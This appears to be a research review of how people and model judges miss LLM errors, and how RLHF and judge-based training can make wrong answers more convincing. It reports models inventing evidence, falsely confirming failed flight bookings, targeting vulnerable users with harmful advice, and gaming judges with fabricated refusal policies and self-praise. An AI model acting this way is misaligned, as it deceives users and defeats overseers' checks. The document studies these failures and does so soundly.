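*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers written by GPT-4o, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed high-school graduates the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to Indian engineering entrance problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 professionals to check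 GPT-5's solutions to 15 reasoning problems. Seven solutions had a planted error that made the conclusion inconsistent with the reasoning above it.

| Study | What accompanied the answer | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 21.8% |
| | Explanation | 17.2% |
| | Sources | 31.8% |
| | Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 45.8% |
| | Argument that the answer is right | 42.0% |
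| | The model's full reasoning | 46.0% |
| | Summary of that reasoning | 49.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 53.1% |
| Friedman and colleagues | Short reasoning | about 25% |
| | Medium reasoning | about 54% |
| | Long reasoning | about 31% |

People did poorly in nearly every condition, given that tossing a coin would catch half of the wrong answers. The low figures in the first experiment are partly due to its questions, which Kim and colleagues chose because most people in a pilot study got them wrong. Participants in that experiment found wrong answers more believable than right ones even without an explanation.

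Explanations make people more likely to accept answers, but the evidence that they hide errors is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 75.0% but left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%, which doesn't support their description of reasoning traces as persuasive whether or not the answer is right. With 25 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers, differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

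Length has no simple effect on error detection either. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, people did best with medium-length solutions. But the three length groups included only seven wrong solutions in total, so one or two unusual problems could have produced the difference. The experiment also didn't test solutions longer than 150 words.

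The evidence that length and polish win votes is more consistent. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes in which users compared answers from models with web search. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This suggests that many users didn't open the links, although irrelevant citations may have appeared in answers that were better in other ways.

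### When raters catch more

People judge a model's answers more accurately when they know the subject. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve it. When participants saw only the model's answer, those who said they knew the solution judged that answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for those who said they needed more time or couldn't solve the problem.

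Researchers also seem less impressed by length and citations than the general public. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers who compared answers to scientific questions. A reanalysis, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found no significant effect of length. Answers with many more citations than their rivals were slightly less likely to win, while a more diverse set of citations helped. Expertise may not fully explain these results, because Zhao and colleagues removed formatting and gave both models the same retrieved passages. The votes also record only which answer researchers preferred, so they don't establish how many errors the researchers caught.

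Three of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People caught only 30.3% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, and 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, presenting arguments on both sides gave the highest catch rate, though the sample was too small to be sure of the benefit.

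In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised the share of wrong answers people caught from 21.8% to 31.8% when there was no explanation. With an explanation, people caught only 23.1%. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which users can't count on in practice, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source, they caught 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open them. They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Since participants chose whether to click, the higher catch rate could come from the source, the extra time or the habits of more careful people. None of these experiments randomly assigned people different time limits, so they don't show how much extra time alone would help.

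## Training on human approval: one experiment and its failed replication

The best-known test of whether a model learns to exploit raters' mistakes is Wen and colleagues' experiment, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They had people judge the outputs of language models before and after RLHF, and compared these judgments with gold labels.

### Two tasks and three training signals

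The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer, which three to five people had determined without a time limit, and the most popular wrong answer. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from a collection called APPS.

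Both starting models were small, with 7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate a few hundred written arguments or about 2,100 reference programs. Reinforcement learning then followed, with one of three training signals:

- A task-specific reward model for the reading questions learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected these verdicts for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.
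- A general reward model, also for the reading questions, learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For the programs, the signal was whether the code passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The people who judged the results took no part in the training. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers to the reading questions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had rejected ten other candidates for each group after a trial round, including some who agreed blindly with the model and some who appeared to submit ChatGPT's verdicts as their own.

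For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Those judging answers could consult the passage, but three minutes is too short to read all of it. Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody judged the same question twice.

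### More approval without more correct answers

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Share of outputs misjudged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

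Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, and that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model.

To limit the composition effect, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 in each comparison. This works very well for the reading questions, which had only two options, so both versions had picked the same wrong one and only their arguments differed. It works less well for programs. If a program has one obvious bug and one subtle bug and the model fixes the obvious one, the program is still wrong, but evaluators will find it harder to reject. Some of the increase for programs could therefore come from the model fixing some of its bugs.

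The published figures also make it possible to work out how many more wrong outputs got past the evaluators. Let $A$ be the approval rate, $K$ the share of outputs that are correct and $M$ the share that evaluators misjudge. Misjudged outputs are either wrong ones that evaluators accepted or correct ones that they rejected, so the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted is

$$u = \frac{A + M - K}{2}.$$

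With the general reward model, $A$ rose by 9.4 points and $M$ by 7.4, while $K$ fell by 1.8, so raters approved about 9 more wrong answers per 100 outputs. The drop in correctness can explain at most 1.8 of these. If correctness stayed the same in the other two cases, the increase was about 11 per 100 with the task-specific reward model and 14 per 100 for programs. A wrong choice on a reading question can't be partly repaired, so the increases on those questions mean that the arguments for wrong answers had become more convincing.

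Carelessness does not seem to explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly more time (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests on programs from the trained model. A few gullible evaluators don't explain the results either, because the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and nine out of ten in the programming task. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

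Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold label itself and had evaluators judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other training signals. This suggests that flaws in those signals, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the earlier results. The comparison is stronger for programs, where evaluators' confidence became a better guide to correctness. In the reading task, the control rewarded only the choice of option, so the arguments never improved, and evaluators often said they were unsure. "Unsure" verdicts count as rejections, which keeps the false positive rate down.

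### How the outputs changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. The inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training, but afterwards they looked like proper support. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model produced passages full of economic statistics, which led the evaluator to accept the wrong answer. The trained model also stuck to its position, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The fallacies in the trained model's false causal arguments were also harder to spot.

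Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first. Passing these tests did not reliably mean that a program was better. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but was easier for evaluators to reject. In another, the trained model's program passed 44.7% of the full set, compared with 34.2% for the earlier model's.

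The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. This is a clear case of masking, but some other changes were real improvements. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a cinema-ticket program that looks up the previous customer when there isn't one, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes. Avoiding a crash is repair, even though it also removes a clue that the rest of the program is wrong.

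Wen and colleagues then tried to use a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier version had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with RLHF, even an improved probe did little better than chance. One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent's activity reflected a planted behaviour with a clear trigger, whereas the RLHF model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong. The failure of one kind of probe can't establish this explanation, but it does show that a probe's success on planted flaws doesn't reliably predict whether it will detect flaws that arise in ordinary training.

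### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenge the experiment on the basis of its code. They had planned to extend it to feedback from AI systems, and they reproduced the original training pattern for the reading questions, in which the reward model's score rose and accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

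The code points to two likely reasons. First, neither reward model received the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. Such a reward model accepts wrong answers about as readily as correct ones, so correcting an error adds almost nothing to the reward, but making the argument more persuasive still increases it.

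Second, the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked enough information. It answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly from the full text, so it was a reasonable but imperfect judge. If its judgments are mostly right, the model in training could only guess the answer to most questions and then defend its guess.

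The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed the end of roughly a third of them, and also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the programming result.

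They reran the reading task with the general reward model under three sets of conditions:

| Model and prompts | Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with Llama 2 | Shortened passage for the model, none for the reward model | Fell slightly |
| New, with Llama 3.1 | Shortened passage for the model, none for the reward model | Stayed near chance |
| New, with Llama 3.1 | Full passage for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |

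The new prompts asked the model to reason before choosing an option, whereas the original had asked for the choice first. They also told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the passage. In the last run, training on the reward model's score produced a large gain in correctness, reversing the original result.

Even if people had been as easy to fool in this last run as in the original experiment, the gain in accuracy would have more than offset the higher false positive rate. If a model is 49% accurate and the false positive rate is 46.7%, raters accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers. If it is 72% accurate and the rate is 70.2%, they accept about 20. Chandna and colleagues did not run a human study, so the real rates for the new model are unknown. Their result shows that the model fixed many errors when it had the information to do so, but leaves open whether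 its remaining errors became harder to see.

The middle run is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as a rising score with falling accuracy, and by that definition it had already disappeared when they changed the model and prompts. This seems inconsistent with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The run also doesn't rule out persuasion, because the reward model's score still rose while accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect if the model was learning to argue better without learning to answer better. Only human verdicts could show whether it was.

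The rerun covered one of the three original settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it was missing the same information, and they examined the programming data without repeating the training. They also did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which strained an academic budget.

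### The reply, and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues responded that the flaws in their reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study how training with flawed supervision affects human judgment. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive people, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that a training process does not count as an intentional attempt to produce bad behaviour just because its reward can be gamed. But they accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

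The reply is persuasive on this point, because rewarding plausible arguments differs from rewarding deception, and the evaluators who were misled had no role in the reward. It is weaker on whether ordinary training would produce the outcome, which matters more than whether anyone intended it. Wen and colleagues pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. That may be true, but a developer who noticed that almost nine in ten questions had become unanswerable would presumably change them.

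They also defended leaving out the passage, arguing that people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They cited two earlier experiments on QuALITY in which the judges did not see the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges reached 84% accuracy after reading a debate between two people and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges reached 88% with AI debaters, 78% with an AI adviser, and 60% with no help.

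However, the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had more help. Software marked which quotations really came from the story, and the judges could question a single adviser or read an opponent's objections. The reward models in the disputed experiment had one argument and no way to check it. They don't closely resemble a hurried human reader either, because even a hurried reader who has the passage can search it for a suspicious quotation.

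Khan and colleagues' results support the underlying concern in another way. They generated several arguments for each adviser and kept the one that a preference model found most persuasive. The more they selected for persuasiveness, the less accurate the judge became, because advisers defending the wrong answer gained more from the selection than those defending the right one. This happened even though the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could see which quotations were genuine. With two debaters, the same kind of selection made judges more accurate. Each adviser had to defend the answer it was assigned, so it could not correct a wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that selection for persuasion can hide errors from a model judge, but not how often a model free to change its answer would hide its errors.

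The original experiment still shows that training can make errors more convincing to people. Chandna and colleagues did not dispute the human verdicts, and the comparison on reading questions that both versions got wrong isolates the influence of the arguments well. The effect even carried over from reward models without the passage to people who had it. But the model usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which are exactly the conditions under which the theory predicts hiding. We can therefore infer little from the size of the effect about training in which both have the information they need, and the claim to have studied a standard RLHF pipeline is not true of the reading task.

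The programming result is more reliable, because most problem descriptions were complete and even two simple tests carry some information about correctness, but its interpretation is less clear. The training signal resembled the evaluators' own tests, so programs that did well in training were likely to pass those tests too. That is enough to explain why evaluators missed more errors, whether or not the code also became obscure, deliberately or accidentally. A rerun with higher length limits for problems and programs would show how much of the loss of readability remains.

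### A model that has the facts

One objection to the reading experiment is that the model could seldom have given an informed answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where the model always could. A chatbot advised shoppers using a complete table of each product's features and price, which the shopper could learn about only by asking. When the table marked a feature as unspecified, the honest answer was that nobody knew. A 70-billion-parameter model played the shopper and rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. As the chatbot was trained on these ratings, satisfaction ratings rose but the shopper's true benefit fell.

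In one case, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did. Liang and colleagues also trained a version on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after learning how the purchase turned out. This version correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

They then tested both versions with 200 people on ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at the lowest price.

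| Training ratings given | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Average benefit | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although people who used the first chatbot would have done better on average to buy nothing. This is direct evidence that a rater can be satisfied with a model that withholds or misstates facts it has. However, the evidence comes from a shop built for the experiment, where the shopper had no other source of information and a model gave the training ratings. The human study also compared two trained chatbots but left out the model they started from, so the evidence that training made matters worse comes from the simulation.

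*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a marketplace benchmark. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language measured also became more common, including paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, paltering rose by only 4.1% and unverified claims by 4.2%, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

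### Users are different from paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their doubts are about training on paid annotators' judgments, which they distinguish from training on users' reactions. One of them, Micah Carroll, had co-written the main study of training on users' reactions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made responses with good reactions more likely and those with bad reactions less likely, and the updated model then held new conversations. The conversations covered four settings: therapy-like support, questions about whether to try something harmful, political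 questions, and requests to book a flight or something similar.

The booking task is the most relevant to hidden errors. The booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see this. Users tended to react badly when the model reported the failure, so it learned other responses. Often it claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. The model couldn't make the booking work, so its only alternative to hiding the failure was to disclose it, which the feedback penalized.

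Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. The filter therefore changed how the model concealed the failure but didn't make the model disclose it. Filters worked better in some other settings, though no single filter was best in every setting. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to stop harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it did improve scores on safety benchmarks.

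In the therapy setting, most simulated users reacted well to sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged such behaviour only in them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a great deal during a conversation. Annotators also follow written guidelines and rate whatever they receive, while users react when they feel like it and often want something from the answer, such as agreement. An employer can also train annotators or give them more time.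 But a user eventually discovers that there is no seat on the plane, which an annotator reading the conversation never will. That discovery helps training only if the user rates the answer afterward.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues argued that a small minority of people probably react like their simulated users, and that a small minority was enough. They also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, reasoning that annotators should be harder to fool than users. Later criticism by Carroll and his co-authors weakens that support because it leaves less evidence that ordinary training fools annotators.

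Evidence from real users concerns more visible faults. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on the heart emojis that users attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user prompts. A small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered a separate helpfulness score by 4%. With three times that weight, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

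The chatbot became more cheerful and began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This was reward hacking without concealment, since anyone can see an unwanted goodbye. But Han and colleagues also found that their model of users' hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Training on such a signal does little to correct factual errors, so accuracy has to come from other parts of the training. OpenAI drew a related conclusion about its flattering GPT-4o update. It believes that signals from users, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

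## Training against model judges

Chandna and colleagues' rerun had no human verdicts on the new outputs. A model judge can grade every output at every stage of training, so researchers can plot its scores against a separate measure of correctness. Model judges also score images, video and factual accuracy, but the cleanest experiments use mathematics and code, where exact answers or tests provide the gold label.

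When a task has no exact answer, a second judge can be used to check the training judge's scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge scores answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from a different model family grade the same answers. A training judge that only scored too high by a fixed amount would still show the same rises and falls as the stronger judge. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model has learned something that only the training judge rewards.

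In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a rigid format, a blessing, or praise for itself. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already relatively common in good answers. This is evidence about how easily a model learns to exploit its rater, which the theory leaves open, but it comes from only six runs of one small model. Exploiting the bonus also hindered real improvement. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

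### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong. In the self-play experiment, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct solution. Zhou then used these verdicts as the preferences for direct preference optimisation.

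On 1,319 new questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, so the judge accepted about 72 wrong answers per 100 outputs, up from about 51. Fixing errors cannot by itself raise that number. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and were cleanly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

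Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first, which left it little room to fix its errors. Even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy only slightly. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap between approval and accuracy reached only 8.6 points. This fits the theory, in which hiding errors is most rewarding when a model makes many of them and has trouble fixing them. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model played both roles, approval rose without accuracy in only three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

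Selecting outputs with a model judge can have a similar effect without any training. In another experiment, a small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate was 20 points when a program was picked at random, and it widened to 59 points when the program the judge rated highest was picked. The share of correct programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

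### Whether other judges catch the errors

If self-play had merely found quirks of one judge, another judge should have rejected the new answers. Zhou had several judges grade the wrong answers from before and after self-play:

| Judge | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.5% | 83.3% |
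| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| One judge from each family, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool, although the change was much smaller for Llama than for the Qwen models. Requiring three judges to agree helped, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When this panel provided the training signal, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had no part in that training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

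Stronger judges do help on open-ended questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for were ones where all three leading models on a panel rejected the credit. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

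Part of the rise under the weak judge could be a composition effect, because the model has fewer easy criteria left to satisfy as training goes on. But the panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. Between steps 200 and 450, the medical model also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. Many of the false credits were for criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them, or for claims that the judge inferred but the answer never made.

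A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, so training rewarded adding claims, and the number of false claims rose too. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and all these verdicts came from models. The result is mostly neglect of accuracy rather than concealment, since the same judges marked the answers down when they could consider overall quality.

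A comparison judge can also be fooled, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges earned top scores from their own judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from both, which would look like real improvement on a graph.

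Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a model based on Llama 3.1 refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line that marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up the text of a policy that banned this kind of essay. The model used this strategy consistently across about 100 outputs they inspected. The strategy still worked on the gold-standard judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it.

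The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trained model scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. One of its tricks was to invent requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not.

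GPT-4.1's mistakes are better evidence of a weakness shared between judges than the gold-standard judge's mistakes are. The small reasoning judges were trained to copy the gold-standard judge's reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step, models trained against the small judges no longer scored well with the gold-standard judge.

Some tricks that earn high scores in training work less well on a new grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers flagged for asserting their own correctness averaged 0.83 in training, but 0.42 when Qwen3-32B regraded them and had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

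### Attempts to improve the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of work with systems that review contracts, check compliance and assess code. These systems improve by rewriting their prompts, without changing the underlying model. One model diagnoses why the current prompt fails, a second drafts a change and a third grades the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the change, reruns the test cases, and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate has not fallen.

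In one case, a judge compared the system's explanations of its decisions with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The loop responded by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation came with a stock introduction full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system became no more precise at finding defects, though Wahi gives no figures for that precision. The size of the jump is uncertain. Each compliance test had fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 can produce both percentages, so the two rates apparently cover different sets of cases. The example still shows how easily wording can raise a judge's score.

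Wahi also tried to bring a judge of code quality closer to expert opinion. The judge exactly matched the reference score in 80% of a calibration subset of 10 cases (15 elsewhere in the paper), but in only 51.9% of all 54 code directories. The drop looks like overfitting, though the labels may explain part of it. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the other 39.

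More precise definitions, limits on scores for known defects and instructions to verify each step never raised agreement above the initial 46.3% in six rounds of calibration. Only having the judge write its reasons before its score helped, raising agreement to 51.9%. This is weak evidence that the order matters more than the content of the rubric, because matches rose only from 25 to 28 and the results come from single runs.

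Zhou found a much larger effect from changing the order of the judge's work. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers after self-play. Telling it to recompute the solution with the proposed answer in view lowered this to 71.9%. Making it write its own answer before comparing the two lowered it to 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it could have caught most of the errors, but it tended to accept the answer it was shown.

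A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$\text{false positive rate} \leq 1 - \text{judge's accuracy}.$$

When Zhou trained a model using a judge that solved each problem independently, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the reward for convincing errors, but accuracy barely changed, so the model didn't learn to solve more problems. The method also requires a final answer that the judge can match exactly, which an essay or a medical consultation doesn't have.

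*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) calls this method commit-first judging and examines whether common software uses it. Of 27 default judge configurations from eight evaluation frameworks, three were for subjective tasks, to which the method doesn't apply, and none of the other 24 used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the proposed answer already in view, and a typo shared by all nine shows that they derive from the same prompt. Developers often change the defaults, so these counts don't establish how deployed judges work.

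Gozel then tested one of these defaults on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions per round for 12 rounds, and the best two from each round served as starting points for the next. Half of a solution's score came from tests that the search could use, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. A hidden set of tests measured correctness. On two tasks, the solutions were correct from the start. For the other two, the table gives the number of solutions, out of 96 in each of two runs, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests:

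| Task | Default judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs also merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the responsible line, described what it did and praised it, so the error was visible and the judge shared the misunderstanding. In the second run, the judge wrongly passed 93 of 96 solutions, which means it must have wrongly passed at least five of the first eight, before any selection. The search mostly preserved a mistake that the writer and the judge shared. Wahi describes a similar failure, in which a judge gave a software library 4 out of 5 and called its error handling defensive, although the code silently discarded every error.

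Commit-first judging failed on the durations task because the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed input. In one run, the final solutions scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly matching the judge's solution, while the evaluation gave them 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958. With the default judge, both runs ended with fully correct programs.

A cheap check could have predicted the trouble. When Gozel asked the judges to solve the tasks themselves, Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. With Haiku as the default judge, only 4 of 96 solutions passed wrongly. Neither model ever solved the duration task. If Opus really solves the interval task only a third of the time, commit-first judging needed some luck to succeed in both runs, since a wrong solution from the judge could have endorsed the same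 bug. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the data needed to check these results.)

### Whether people would notice

Many of these tricks work on model judges but would look bad to a person. Anyone who asked for an essay would notice a refusal, and most readers would find self-praise or a stock introduction odd. Developers can find them by reading a sample of outputs. But penalising the visible signs can leave the behaviour in place in a less visible form, as with the filtered booking conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

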